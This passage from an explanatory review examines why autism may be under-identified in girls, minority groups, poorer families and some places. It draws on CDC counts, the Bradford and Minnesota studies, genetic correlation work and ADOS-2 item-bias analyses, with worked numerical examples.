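| Source | Diagnosed boys | Diagnosed girls | Undiagnosed boys | Undiagnosed girls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Parents | 46.4% | 47.1% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Clinicians' observations | 38.8% | 33.2% | 16.9% | 14.6% |
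| Teachers | 63.0% | 40.8% | 36.6% | 30.6% |

Parents described diagnosed girls and boys as about equally atypical, but teachers reported far fewer problems in the girls. Girls may hide their traits at school and relax at home, or teachers may overlook difficulties in girls who behave well in class. Among the undiagnosed children, parents reported more problems in girls than in boys, while clinicians observed slightly fewer. Either the clinicians missed some of the girls' problems, or parents expect better social skills from daughters and so notice more problems.

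### Anxiety, eating disorders and earlier diagnoses

Young autistic girls don't appear to be more anxious or depressed than autistic boys. Cruz and colleagues pooled seven studies in which parents rated such problems, mostly in children, and found no significant sex difference. Girls had slightly more disruptive behaviour, the opposite of what the usual description predicts.

The difference seems to emerge in adolescence. According to Napolitano and colleagues, autistic girls have more depressive symptoms than autistic boys in early adolescence, but boys later reach similar levels. Autistic women are diagnosed with anxiety and depression more often than autistic men, but these conditions are also more common in non-autistic women than in non-autistic men, so the difference isn't necessarily specific to autism.

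A clinician who sees an anxious teenager may treat the anxiety without asking about autism. Napolitano and colleagues report that autistic women have often had earlier diagnoses of depression, anxiety, anorexia or personality disorder. At the Australian clinic, 26% of the girls diagnosed with autism already had another psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 21% of the boys. Among the children not diagnosed with autism, four of 20 girls and four of 46 boys had one. The girls were older on average, so they had had more time to receive other diagnoses, but a difference probably remained after the researchers allowed for age.

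Genetic evidence supports a particular link between anorexia and autism in females. In *Uncovering the Role of Biological Sex in the Divergent Genetic Profiles*, Breunig, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) calculated genetic correlations, which measure how far the same common genetic variants influence two conditions. A correlation of 1 means complete overlap and 0 means none. The correlation with anorexia was 0.38 for autism in females and 0.12 for autism in males. This gives clinicians a reason to consider autism in girls with anorexia, though it doesn't show how many of them are autistic.

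### The problem of studying diagnosed girls

Almost all these comparisons use children who already have a diagnosis, which Tsirgiotis and colleagues point out is circular. If the criteria and tests fit boys better, the girls who are diagnosed will be those who most resemble autistic boys. A study of these girls may then find little difference between the sexes because clinicians have already excluded the girls who differ most.

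Suppose 50 of every 100 autistic girls have only subtle signs, compared with 25 of every 100 autistic boys. Suppose also that clinicians diagnose, in childhood, 80% of those with obvious signs and 20% of those with subtle signs, regardless of sex.

| | Share with the quiet presentation: girls | Share with the quiet presentation: boys |
|---|---:|---:|
| All autistic children | 50% | 25% |
| Those diagnosed in childhood | 20% | 8% |
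| Those missed in childhood | 80% | 57% |

A study of diagnosed children would find a difference of 12 percentage points instead of the true 25. A study of women diagnosed as adults would overstate the difference, because it would recruit women whom clinicians missed as girls. Comparing these women with boys diagnosed in childhood would give a difference of 72 points.

Studies of people who identify themselves as autistic may exaggerate the difference further. A woman may decide she is autistic because she recognises herself in a description of female autism. A study that recruits such women will tend to confirm the description, whether or not it is accurate.

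Selection can also make diagnosed girls look more severely affected. Tsirgiotis and colleagues cite studies in which emotional and behavioural problems raised the chance of an autism diagnosis more for girls than for boys. If girls must have these problems to be diagnosed, the problems will be common among diagnosed girls even if they are not typical of autistic girls in general.

The San Diego programme avoided some of this selection by screening toddlers in the general population. But screening could still miss children with subtle traits, and the researchers counted toddlers as autistic only if they scored high enough on the ADOS. The results are good evidence that girls and boys with visible autism at age two resemble each other, but weaker evidence about girls whose autism becomes noticeable only at school.

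Tsirgiotis and colleagues reduced the problem by including children who had just missed a diagnosis. But all of these children had reached a specialist clinic, and nobody knows how many of the 20 undiagnosed girls were autistic. Families and professionals also influence who reaches a clinic. In one American study described in *Barriers to Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis for Young Women and Girls*, parents of boys were 2.43 times as likely as parents of girls to name autism as a concern.

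### The female protective effect

The main rival explanation for the sex ratio is that fewer girls are autistic because something in female biology protects them. According to this theory, known as the female protective effect, a girl needs greater genetic or environmental risk than a boy to become autistic. Girls with less risk than that would have few or no autistic traits, so clinicians would be right not to diagnose them.

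Autistic females tend to carry more genetic risk variants than autistic males, as Andersen, Talukdar and colleagues (2026) note in *Transcriptomic convergence and the female protective effect in autism*. A female protective effect could produce this pattern, but so could diagnostic bias. Suppose a boy's traits equal his risk load R, while protection reduces a girl's traits to R − p. Clinicians diagnose boys whose traits exceed a threshold d, but bias leads them to diagnose girls only above d + b. A boy then needs a load above d for a diagnosis, and a girl one above d + p + b. Researchers who measure only the loads of diagnosed children can't tell how much of the difference comes from protection (p) and how much from bias (b).

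To separate a protective effect in girls from bias in diagnosis, researchers have to measure traits in children with and without a diagnosis. If girls are protected, they should have milder traits than boys with the same genetic load. If clinicians are biased, these girls should have equally strong traits but fewer diagnoses. Burrows's study of younger siblings of autistic children found nearly equal numbers of girls and boys with marked traits. This gives some support to the bias explanation, but the study did not compare children with the same genetic load.

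Nazari and colleagues found that autistic girls and boys had similar symptoms, and they argue that this doesn't fit the idea that girls carry a higher genetic load and are therefore more severely affected. But the finding isn't strong evidence against a protective effect in girls, because a girl with a high load and some protection could have the same traits as a boy with a lower load.

Researchers had little idea what the protective factor might be until Andersen and colleagues identified a candidate, a gene on the X chromosome called ZFX. They grew immature nerve cells in the laboratory and reduced the activity of autism-linked genes one at a time. Nearly all of the disruptions had similar effects, particularly on other autism-linked genes. Andersen had expected the genes to fall into groups with different effects, according to Gray (2026) in *Scientists may be closer to explaining a long-standing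 autism mystery*.

ZFX regulates many of those genes. Females have two X chromosomes, and although most genes on one are switched off, ZFX stays active on both, which could help protect the developing brain (McRae, *One gene could explain why autism appears to affect boys more than girls*, 2026). Donna Werling, a geneticist outside the team, calls the work one of the first direct links between sex differences in biology and the regulation of autism genes, according to The Transmitter's *X chromosome gene may explain autism’s sex bias* (2026). But the nerve cells came from a single male cell line. The experiment suggests how protection could work, not that ZFX prevents autism in girls or how much of the sex ratio it might explain.

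Protection and bias could both exist. For example, if there were really two autistic boys for every autistic girl, protection could explain that ratio, and missed diagnoses in girls could explain why the ratio is higher among diagnosed children.

### Sex or age at diagnosis

Some apparent sex differences may really be differences between people diagnosed early and late. *Age at Autism Diagnosis in the Norwegian Mother, Father, and Child Cohort* covers 2,483 autistic young people. Females made up 17.7% of those diagnosed by age eight and 55.1% of those diagnosed at 15 or later. In a study that compares autistic males and females of all ages, the females will therefore tend to have been diagnosed later.

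People diagnosed later are also more likely than those diagnosed earlier to have social and behavioural difficulties that emerged or grew during adolescence, as well as ADHD, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder, according to SFARI's *Age at Autism Diagnosis Linked to Distinct Genetic Profiles* (2026). This profile resembles the usual description of autism in women. Common genetic variants explain only about 11% of the variation in age at diagnosis, according to The Transmitter's *Genetic profiles separate early late autism diagnoses*.

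In the study that Dolan reported in October 2026, Breunig and colleagues tried to separate sex from age at diagnosis. Using data on 15,025 autistic males and 4,845 autistic females, they found a genetic correlation of 0.81 between autism in the two sexes. The genetic correlation between early-diagnosed and late-diagnosed autism was only 0.42. Of autism's genetic relationships with 68 other traits, such as depression and educational attainment, only two differed significantly by sex, while 31 differed by age at diagnosis.

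The study did not directly compare early-diagnosed boys with early-diagnosed girls; the figure of 0.81 covers males and females diagnosed at any age. For early-diagnosed autism, the researchers showed that sex could not explain its genetic links with certain cognitive and educational traits. They could not show this for late-diagnosed autism, because it overlapped almost completely with autism in both males (a correlation of 0.99) and females (0.91). These correlations do not support the idea that late-diagnosed autism is a distinctively female form.

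The results also don't rule out a protective effect. A genetic correlation shows whether the same variants matter in both sexes, but not whether girls need more of them to develop autism. The data came from diagnosed people, so if clinicians miss girls with a different genetic profile, the true correlation could be lower.

### Boys with the same presentation

If many boys share the "female" presentation, calling it that could lead clinicians to miss them. In the Norwegian cohort, about 394 of the 877 people diagnosed at 15 or later were male. On the CAT-Q, a sex difference of 0.30 standard deviations implies that about 38% of autistic males score above the average autistic female. In the invented example above, clinicians miss 40 quiet girls and 20 quiet boys, so a third of the quiet children they miss are boys.

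The idea can also be unhelpful for girls who don't fit it. A clinician who expects an autistic girl to be anxious, sociable and good at masking may overlook one who is disruptive or has no interest in friends.

Dividing autistic people into male and female types also leaves out those whose gender identity differs from their recorded sex. *Behavioural phenotypes of autism in autistic and nonautistic gender clinic-referred youth* compares 41 autistic young people referred to a gender clinic with 53 autistic young people whose gender matched their recorded sex. Examiners who observed their autistic traits gave the two groups similar overall scores but recorded fewer repetitive behaviours in the gender clinic group. The CAT-Q studies that Cruz and colleagues pooled included only 35 non-binary people, too few to show whether they camouflage more or less than others.

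Nazari and colleagues suggest that studying subgroups of autistic people may be more informative than comparing the sexes. The neuroscientist Uta Frith goes further, calling autism a "ragbag of different conditions" in Progress Educational Trust's *Early and late diagnosed autism have different genetic signatures*. Clinicians can find more of the children they now miss without settling this question, by asking about camouflaging, ordinary-looking but intense interests, and differences between home and school in every assessment. But they may also diagnose more children who are not autistic, because anxiety and trouble with friends are common in other children too.

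## Differences by race, ethnicity, income and place

In the 2000s and early 2010s, American researchers found higher rates of autism among white children and children in better-off neighbourhoods. White children now have the lowest recorded rate of any large racial or ethnic group, and the rate in poor neighbourhoods is at least as high as in rich ones. This change could mean that clinicians no longer overlook autistic children from minorities, but the rates alone are not enough to establish this, because autism may not be equally common or equally obvious in every group.

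### What the American figures count

The reversal appears in the counts of the CDC's monitoring network. *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports the count for 2022, which covered 274,857 eight-year-olds at 16 sites. Staff collect records from clinics, state programmes and schools, but don't examine the children themselves. They count a child as autistic if the records contain a written autism diagnosis in a developmental evaluation, a school's decision that the child qualifies for special education because of autism, or an autism code in the health records.

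In 2022 the staff counted 8,854 children, or 32.2 per 1,000. Each of the three kinds of evidence was present for just over two-thirds of the children, and about a third had all three. Counting only written diagnoses would have given a rate of 22.5 per 1,000, so the network's figures are broader than a count of clinicians' diagnoses.

The counts up to 2016, which Furnier and colleagues analysed, were even broader in one respect, because clinicians also included undiagnosed children whose recorded behaviour met the criteria. The network dropped this step from 2018, according to *Autism Prevalence, Co-occurring Intellectual Disability, and Support Needs Differ* (2026), a study from its Minnesota site. Since then, the counts have left out autistic children whom no clinic or school has identified, even if a teacher described their behaviour in detail.

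### The reversal

The gap between Black and white children in rates of identified autism was already small by the mid-2010s. *Timing of the Diagnosis of Autism in African American Children* (Constantino, Abbacchi and colleagues, 2020) cites network figures published in 2018 of 16 per 1,000 for Black children and 17.2 for white children. The rate for Black children matched the rate for white children in the 2016 count, and the rate for Hispanic children did so in the 2018 count. In 2020, both groups had higher rates than white children.

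By 2022 the rate was 27.7 per 1,000 among white children, 33.0 among Hispanic children, 36.6 among Black children and 38.2 among Asian or Pacific Islander children. The Black rate was clearly higher than the white rate at ten of the twelve sites with enough children to compare the two. In Maryland it was almost double the white rate (36.8 against 19.3). In Arkansas the two were about equal, and in Indiana the Black rate was slightly lower, though that difference could be due to chance.

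The change in method doesn't explain why the order reversed in 2020, because the network used the same case definition in 2018, 2020 and 2022. White children's rate rose by about 60% from the figure published in 2018, while Black children's rate more than doubled, although the sites were not all the same. Autism is unlikely to have become twice as common among Black children so quickly. Shaw and colleagues consider the reversal consistent with better access to assessment for groups that services used to overlook. If they are right, the low rates of the 2000s reflected many missed children.

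Access to diagnosis can improve and still be unequal. Nobody knows the true rates of autism, but suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 Black children and 30 of every 1,000 white children were autistic. If all the identifications in the 2022 figures were correct, clinics and schools would have found 73% of the autistic Black children and 92% of the autistic white children.

### Autism with and without intellectual disability

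The reversal may hide missed children. One sign is the large share of Black autistic children who also have an intellectual disability. Among autistic children with data on intellectual ability, the share was 52.8% for Black children and 32.7% for white children. The network counts a child as having an intellectual disability if the child's latest IQ score was 70 or below or if an examiner stated that the child had one.

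Multiplying these shares by the overall rates gives separate rates for autism with and without intellectual disability.

| Group | Overall rate per 1,000 | Share with intellectual disability | Rate with intellectual disability | Rate without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 36.6 | 52.8% | 19.3 | 17.3 |
| White | 27.7 | 32.7% | 9.1 | 18.6 |
| Hispanic | 33.0 | 38.8% | 12.8 | 20.2 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 38.2 | 43.9% | 16.8 | 21.4 |

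In these figures, Black children's higher overall rate of autism is due entirely to children who also have an intellectual disability. The rate of autism without intellectual disability is slightly lower among Black children than white children, about 17 per 1,000 compared with 19. Autistic children of average intelligence are easier to overlook, so bias would be more likely to show up in the last column. There is no sign there of underdiagnosis among Hispanic or Asian children, whose rates are higher than white children's both with and without intellectual disability.

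The calculation has a serious weakness, because only 61.4% of the autistic children had any cognitive data. It applies the same rate of intellectual disability to the rest, but clinicians may be more likely to give an IQ test when they suspect a disability. If none of the untested children had an intellectual disability, the rate of autism without intellectual disability would be about 25 per 1,000 for Black children and 22 for white children, reversing the order. The two rates would be equal if intellectual disability were about 70% as common among untested children as among tested ones. IQ scores in young children can also change, and half of the children's most recent tests took place before about age five and a half.

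The Minnesota study has far more complete data, with IQ information for 85% of its 533 autistic children. It combines the 2014 and 2016 counts for the Minneapolis and Saint Paul area, when clinicians still reviewed the files of undiagnosed children. Among autistic children, it found intellectual disability in 14% of white children, 37% of non-Somali Black children and 39% of Hispanic children. The same multiplication gives rates of autism without intellectual disability of about 21 per 1,000 for white children, 15 for Black children and 11 for Hispanic children. This gap is too large for the missing IQ data to explain. But the figures come from one metropolitan area and predate the national reversal, so they are weaker evidence about current differences.

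Autism severity ratings also differ by race. Clinicians can rate autism from level 1 (requiring some support) to level 3 (requiring very substantial support). In *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Severity Levels*, Russell, Tinker and colleagues (2026) looked for these ratings in the records of 15,450 autistic children aged four or eight. For social communication, Black children were 31% less likely than white children to have a level 1 rating and 22% more likely to have a level 3 rating, after adjustment for intellectual disability, age, sex and site. The researchers suggest that Black children without an intellectual disability may be going unidentified. However, only 40.4% of the children had any rating, Black children were less likely than white children to have one, and clinicians often disagree about the levels.

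### Can missed children explain the excess?

Missed diagnoses don't seem to explain the whole difference in intellectual disability between Black and white autistic children. If clinicians overlook Black autistic children of average intelligence, those with an intellectual disability will make up a larger share of the Black children who are diagnosed. Constantino and colleagues tested this explanation on figures published in 2018, in which 44% of Black and 22% of white autistic children had an intellectual disability. They assumed that the rate of autism diagnosis was lower among Black children only because some were missed, and that none of the missed children had an intellectual disability. Adding those children to the Black total lowered the share with an intellectual disability only from 44% to 41%.

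That calculation assumes that autism is equally common in both groups and that nobody missed any white children. Without those assumptions, missed children could explain the difference, but only if there were a great many of them. For the 2022 share of Black autistic children with an intellectual disability to fall from 52.8% to the white level of 32.7%, about 59 of every 1,000 Black children would have to be autistic. Clinics and schools would have identified fewer than half of the autistic Black children without an intellectual disability. This is possible but seems unlikely, so at least part of the excess is probably real.

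Shaw and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the higher rate of intellectual disability among Black autistic children. Premature birth can injure the brain, and in 2022 it accounted for 12.3% of births to Black mothers and 7.6% of births to white mothers. Lead poisoning and head injuries also cause intellectual disability and are linked to poverty. Children who start therapy late may miss gains in language and cognitive scores. But Constantino and colleagues studied 584 Black autistic children and found no significant association between IQ and premature birth, family income or the IQ of parents and siblings. The cause of the higher rate is still unknown.

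Black children could have higher rates of intellectual disability than white children and still be less likely to receive an autism diagnosis when their difficulties are mild. The Transmitter's *Racial, economic disparities skew New Jersey data on autism, intellectual disability* describes 16 years of data in which Black children were significantly more likely than white children to be identified with both conditions. Counts of identified children can't show whether this difference comes from higher rates of intellectual disability, underdiagnosis of autism in Black children with mild difficulties, or both.

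### Comparing traits with diagnoses

A better test measures traits in all the children in a study, then checks which children have a diagnosis. Lyall and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Correlates of Autism*, did this with 8,224 participants in ECHO, an American research programme on children's health. Parents filled in the SRS, the questionnaire on autistic traits, and reported whether a clinician had diagnosed autism. The researchers treated scores above 65 as high, a cutoff one and a half standard deviations above the average of 50.

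Black children were about as likely as white children to have a high SRS score, but their odds of a diagnosis were 24% lower, as would be expected if Black children were underdiagnosed. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 6% higher, so the data are also compatible with no difference. Interpreting the gap as underdiagnosis also assumes that Black and white parents answer the SRS in the same way. If Black parents gave higher ratings to the same behaviour, Black children would have milder traits than white children with the same scores.

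The mismatch was larger for education. Children of more educated mothers had 60% lower odds of a high SRS score, but only 27% lower odds of a diagnosis. Children of less educated mothers therefore seem to receive fewer diagnoses than their measured traits would predict. ECHO (2025), in its own summary of the study, suggests considering more screening for minority families and families with less education.

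### South Asian children in Bradford

In *Sex and Ethnicity Disparities in Autism Diagnosis*, Shore, Evans and colleagues used a different measure in Bradford, an English district where about half the children are White British and more than a third have South Asian heritage. Teachers in England assess every child in a state-funded school at age four or five. The researchers linked these assessments to the family doctors' records of 55,054 children, which ran to age 18.

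By age 18, 3.96% of White British children had a recorded autism diagnosis, compared with 1.08% of South Asian children. At the White British rate, about 810 South Asian children would have had a diagnosis instead of 222.

In the teachers' assessments, a larger share of South Asian than White British children fell short of the expected level of development, and a larger share had low scores for personal, social and emotional development. Of all the children with these low scores, 7.9% were later diagnosed with autism, compared with 1.75% of the other children. Yet among children with similarly low scores, South Asian children were about 71% less likely than White British children to be diagnosed.

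Diagnosis also depended more on visible difficulties among South Asian children. Those who fell short of the expected level were 6.4 times as likely to be diagnosed as those who reached it, compared with 2.6 times among White British children. This is what one would expect if South Asian children needed more obvious problems before anyone referred them.

However, a five-year-old may score low on school readiness for reasons other than autism, such as poverty, another developmental condition or limited English. If these reasons are more common among South Asian children, a smaller share of their low scorers will be autistic, and the comparison will exaggerate the number of missed children. Teachers may also judge children from some groups more harshly. But the gap in diagnosis is so large that only very large errors could account for all of it.

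The same assessments provide weaker evidence that autistic girls are being missed. Girls scored better than boys, which is compatible with a real sex difference in autism. Girls were still less likely to be diagnosed than boys with the same score. The researchers interpret this as a sign of masking and poor recognition, but it could also be because low scores in girls more often have causes other than autism.

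Roman-Urrestarazu and colleagues, cited by Shore and colleagues, found that Black pupils had the highest rate of autism among pupils in England, in contrast to the South Asian pattern. They attributed most of this association to social disadvantage. A dataset that combined Black and South Asian children into one "ethnic minority" group could show little or no gap with white children.

Rates also differ within broad American racial categories. In the Minnesota study, the rate was 32.6 per 1,000 among Somali children and 23.7 among other Black children. Hmong children, whose families have roots in Southeast Asia, had a rate of 15.4. Somali and Hmong families in Minnesota both have lower incomes and less education than average, so disadvantage alone doesn't predict whether a group's rate is high or low. Studies in Sweden and Norway have also found high rates among children of East African mothers.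 Researchers have not established why.

### How long Black children wait

Even when Black autistic children receive a diagnosis, it often comes years after their parents first worried. Constantino and colleagues interviewed the parents of 584 Black autistic children in a genetic study at four American centres. On average, the parents first became concerned when their child was 23 months old and told a professional at 29 months. The child first received services at 42 months but wasn't diagnosed until 65 months.

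The study had no white comparison group, so its average gap of 42.3 months between first concern and diagnosis can't be used to measure racial inequality, although many writers cite it that way. Some very late diagnoses also raised the average age at diagnosis. The median age was 48 months, slightly below the median of 52 months for children of all races in the CDC figures that the researchers used for comparison. Washington University, where Constantino worked, puts the national difference between white and Black children at about six months. Most of the 42.3-month gap may therefore reflect delays in the system that also affect white children.

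The interviews are more useful for explaining the delays before diagnosis. About 42% of the families saw several professionals before diagnosis, and 14.5% needed six or more visits. Nearly a third said a shortage of professionals had contributed to the delay. Children who could speak waited an average of 47 months after their parents' first concern, compared with 20 months for those who could not. As with intellectual disability, children with less obvious difficulties waited longer.

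A mistaken first diagnosis can also delay an autism diagnosis. According to the review *The Diagnosis of Autism*, American children from minorities are more likely than white children to be diagnosed with ADHD, conduct disorder or adjustment disorder before autism. *Exploring Factors of Diagnostic Timing Among Black Autistic Youth* compares Black families whose children were diagnosed by age two, at three or four, and at five or later. Parents who reported a misdiagnosis were more likely to have a child in a later group. Parents in the latest group had also noticed the first signs later. All three groups reported similar levels of racial barriers, so those barriers don't explain why some Black children were diagnosed earlier than others, though they could still delay diagnosis for Black children as a whole.

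### An experiment with school psychologists

Unlike records, an experiment can show whether a professional would have judged the same child differently if the child had been white. Golson, Haverkamp and colleagues (2022) recruited 229 practising school psychologists for *Influences of student race/ethnicity and gender on autism special education classification considerations*. Each read one of eight descriptions of a student with possible signs of autism, which were identical except for the student's race or ethnicity and gender. The psychologists rated how likely they would be to consider classifying the student as autistic and how confident they were in that rating.

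The student's race and gender influenced both ratings, which Golson and colleagues attribute to implicit bias. This is more direct evidence of biased judgement than any of the surveys provide, because the students' symptoms could not have caused the difference. It is also relevant to the CDC's figures, since the network counts children who have only a school classification. But each version of the description had only about 29 readers. A psychologist who has met a real student, spoken to the parents and seen test results may also rely less on expectations about race and gender. The experiment can't show how many children are missed because of such judgements.

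### Income

In the 2022 count, the rate of autism had no association with neighbourhood income at 11 of the 16 sites. Poorer neighbourhoods had higher rates at the other five, which were in New Jersey, Tennessee, Utah, Wisconsin and Laredo, Texas.

A national survey of parents found a similar pattern by family income. *Prevalence, Socio-Demographic Characteristics, and Co-Morbidities of Autism Spectrum Disorder in US Children* (Salehi, Jaka and colleagues, 2025) analysed the survey's answers about 79,182 children aged three to 17 in 2020 and 2021. The odds of a current autism diagnosis were about half as high for children in households with incomes at least four times the poverty line as for those in the poorest households. Asian children had lower odds of a diagnosis than white children in the survey, whereas they had the highest rate of any large group at the CDC's sites. The survey covers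 the whole country and a wider range of ages than the CDC's count, but only about 40% of the households that received it responded.

Canada is a useful comparison because its public insurance covers medically necessary care for everyone. In *Prevalence and incidence of autism in children and adolescents in Manitoba, Canada*, Singal, Enns and colleagues (2025) found that Manitoba's poorest areas generally had higher rates of diagnosed autism than richer areas, in both towns and the countryside. Rates rose in every income group between 2011 and 2022.

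Higher rates in poor areas don't prove that poor autistic children are as likely as rich ones to receive a diagnosis. Poverty may increase the number of children with developmental difficulties, as the SRS scores by mothers' education suggest. Having an autistic child can also lower a family's income, because some parents work less to care for the child.

Combining all races can hide differences in autism rates between richer and poorer neighbourhoods. Patrick and colleagues, cited by Shaw and colleagues, analysed each racial group in the 2020 count separately. Black, Hispanic and Asian children still had higher rates of autism in richer neighbourhoods, but white children did not.

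Even with these results, the overall pattern by income can be flat or reversed. Suppose 25 per 1,000 white children are identified with autism in all areas, compared with 30 per 1,000 minority children in poor areas and 36 per 1,000 in rich areas. If minority children make up 70% of the children in poor areas and 20% in rich areas, the overall rate is 28.5 per 1,000 in poor areas and 27.2 in rich ones. A test for bias by income alone would miss that minority children in poor areas are less likely to be identified than those in rich areas.

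### Place

In the American count, the rate of identified autism varies more by place than by race or income. In 2022 it ranged from 9.7 per 1,000 children in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 in San Diego, a more than fivefold difference. The largest gap between major racial groups was a factor of 1.4.

Ethnicity doesn't explain the difference between the sites. Among Hispanic children alone, the rate was 10.0 in Laredo, 21.8 in Austin, 26.3 in Puerto Rico, 54.1 in San Diego and 57.7 in Wisconsin. Shaw and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to differences in services and in how local professionals identify autism. They note that research has not shown that living in particular communities makes children more likely to develop autism.

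San Diego has trained hundreds of paediatricians to screen young children and refer them early, and California has regional centres that assess people with disabilities. The Pennsylvania site, which had the second-highest rate, is in a state where Medicaid, the public insurance programme, covers disabled children whatever their parents earn. Health officials in Puerto Rico began a campaign for earlier assessment in 2017. By 2022 the rate there was 47.2 per 1,000 among four-year-olds but 26.4 among eight-year-olds, most of whom were too old to benefit from it in their first years.

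In Laredo, staff found only 47 autistic children among 4,856 eight-year-olds. At the network's average rate there would have been about 156. Among those with a recorded diagnosis, the median age at diagnosis was nearly six, compared with three in San Diego. Many of Laredo's autistic children have probably gone unidentified, because its rate is so far below the average. Some of the difference between Laredo and San Diego could still come from overdiagnosis in San Diego, or from families who moved there for its services. Laredo's four-year-olds already had a higher rate than its eight-year-olds, at 14.2 per 1,000.

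The network covers mostly metropolitan areas, so it provides little information about rural children. A 2021 abstract from *Autism Research*, reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club, compares school classifications across North Carolina. Rural counties had fewer students classified as autistic than urban counties and more classified as having an intellectual disability. Black students were also underrepresented in the autism category and overrepresented in the intellectual disability category. One explanation is that schools with few autism specialists classify some autistic students as intellectually disabled. Those students would receive support, but researchers using the school records would count them as not autistic.

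### Language and insurance

Language barriers are harder to measure, because the large counts usually record a child's ethnicity but not the language spoken at home. Most of the evidence comes from interviews. The Minnesota study cites research in which Hmong parents said they were unsure what autism was, had waited before raising concerns, and felt that professionals were unresponsive when they did. Families also mentioned stigma and a tendency to regard the child's behaviour as normal, so translating a questionnaire would not solve all these problems.

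An earlier study in Minneapolis also found a long delay for Somali children, who were diagnosed with autistic disorder at an average age of 5.9 years, compared with 3.7 years for white children. Every Somali autistic child with cognitive data in that study had an intellectual disability. In the later Minnesota study, which covered a larger area and more children, the share was 40%. Clinicians may have become better at recognising autism in Somali children without an intellectual disability, but the later figure comes from only 30 children.

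Lack of insurance seems to explain little of the delay among families who eventually obtain a diagnosis. In the study by Constantino and colleagues, families waited years even though 98.2% had some kind of insurance when they first became concerned, about half of it private. Only 11.6% blamed the cost of assessment. Because the sample included only families who obtained a diagnosis, it can't show how many uninsured children never receive one.

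Insured families may also face rules about who can make the diagnosis. Some services require a particular test or procedure before they accept a child as autistic. In October 2024 the American Academy of Pediatrics asked insurers to let general paediatricians diagnose autism and to drop requirements for specific or repeated evaluations. These changes could help families who live far from a specialist. Shaw and colleagues point out that they could also make diagnoses less consistent from one place to another.

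### Girls from minority groups

If clinicians overlook both girls and children from some minorities, girls from those minorities may be at a double disadvantage. The Bradford study provides the clearest evidence. The predicted chance of a diagnosis by age 18, adjusted for year group, was as follows:

| Ethnicity | Boys | Girls |
|---|---:|---:|
| White British | 5.12% | 2.41% |
| South Asian | 1.58% | 0.47% |
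| Other | 2.62% | 1.12% |

White British boys were about 11 times as likely as South Asian girls to receive a diagnosis. If the effects of sex and ethnicity multiplied, South Asian girls would have had about a 0.75% chance of diagnosis. Their actual chance was more than a third lower. But this estimate is based on only about 50 diagnosed South Asian girls, and it can't show how much of the gap comes from missed diagnoses. Girls in the "other" category had no such extra disadvantage, but that category combines too many backgrounds to draw firm conclusions about any one of them.

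The American evidence is more limited. Lyall and colleagues found signs that Black girls were less likely to have a diagnosis but more likely to have a high SRS score. Shaw and colleagues report rates for eight-year-olds by sex and by race, but not for combinations of the two.

In Minnesota, all 28 Hmong children who met the definition of autism were boys, although 889 Hmong girls lived in the area. If Hmong girls had met the definition at the same rate as white girls, there would have been about eight of them. Among Somali children, there were about two autistic boys for every autistic girl, compared with more than four among white children. The Somali ratio is based on 13 girls, so a few more or fewer diagnoses would change it considerably.

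## Whether the standard tests measure all groups alike

Comparing children's traits with their diagnoses, as Lyall and Shore did, works only if the test of those traits has no measurement bias. A test has this bias if it gives different scores to children who have the same level of a trait but belong to different groups.

### Real differences and biased items

A gap in average scores doesn't prove that a test is biased, because the groups may differ in the traits it measures. Kalb, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule*, examined the ADOS-2 scores of 6,269 children at an American autism clinic. Black children had higher average scores than white children on all 14 items, including eye contact (1.35 against 1.19). But Black and white children with the same overall level of autism had similar eye-contact scores. The Black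 children at this clinic had more marked traits on average, perhaps because doctors refer Black children only when their difficulties are obvious.

The method behind this comparison looks for differential item functioning, which means that one item works differently in two groups. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each child's overall trait level from all the items on the test.
2. Pick one item and compare children from the two groups who have the same overall level.
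3. Flag the item if one group still scores higher on it.
4. Repeat this for every item, then work out how much the flagged items change the total score.

Suppose a clinic sees 100 boys, 60 of them with strong autistic traits, and 100 girls, 40 of them with strong traits. An examiner records unusual eye contact in 80% of the children with strong traits and 20% of the others, whatever their sex. The examiner therefore records it in 56 boys and 44 girls, but the eye-contact item is not biased, because boys and girls with equal traits are equally likely to have it recorded. If the examiner instead recorded it in only 60% of the girls with strong traits, the item would be biased. The ADOS-2 gives 2 points for unusual eye contact and 0 otherwise, so these girls would score 0.4 points less on average than boys with equally strong traits.

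Researchers usually express the comparison as a curve. For each item, the chance of scoring at least k is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b_k))),

where θ is the child's trait level. The difficulty, b_k, is the trait level at which a child has an even chance of scoring k or more. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the item separates children with weaker and stronger traits. If b_k is higher for girls, a girl needs stronger traits than a boy to get the same score. If a is lower for girls, the item is a poorer guide to their autism.

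When a test item is flagged as working differently for girls and boys, the flag doesn't show why. Examiners may overlook a behaviour in girls, or girls may actually make better eye contact than boys with the same social difficulties.

### The ADOS-2 by race

Kalb and colleagues ran 140 of these tests, covering 14 items in five versions of the scoring, once by race and once by sex. Sixteen (11%) flagged an item, compared with about seven expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

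Eight of the 16 flagged items differed by race. On five of these, a Black child needed stronger autistic traits than a white child to get the same score, so the item would understate the Black child's autism. On two others, the reverse was true. Only one effect was large, for repetitive interests, and it appeared in one version of the test. In every version, the flagged items changed the expected total score by less than one point, which would matter only for a child very near the cutoff.

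Yu, Wyman and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Racial Bias in Scoring the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule*, found errors in the opposite direction. They combined 14 studies from a Philadelphia research centre, covering 735 children and teenagers who had taken Module 3, the version for children who speak fluently. They flagged three of 24 items: language level, offering information about oneself, and compulsions or rituals. On these items, examiners usually gave Black and Asian children higher scores, indicating more autistic traits, than white children with the same overall level. The effect on a 48-point total was only 0.23 points for Black children and 0.16 for Asian children, and none of the three items counts towards the score that clinicians compare with the cutoff.

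The language item shows how such an error could arise. Examiners are supposed to ignore grammatical differences that come from a child's dialect, but one who doesn't know the dialect may count them as mistakes. Yu and colleagues had no data on dialect, so they couldn't check whether this happened. Their final analysis included only 87 Black and 21 Asian children, too few to rule out bias in other items.

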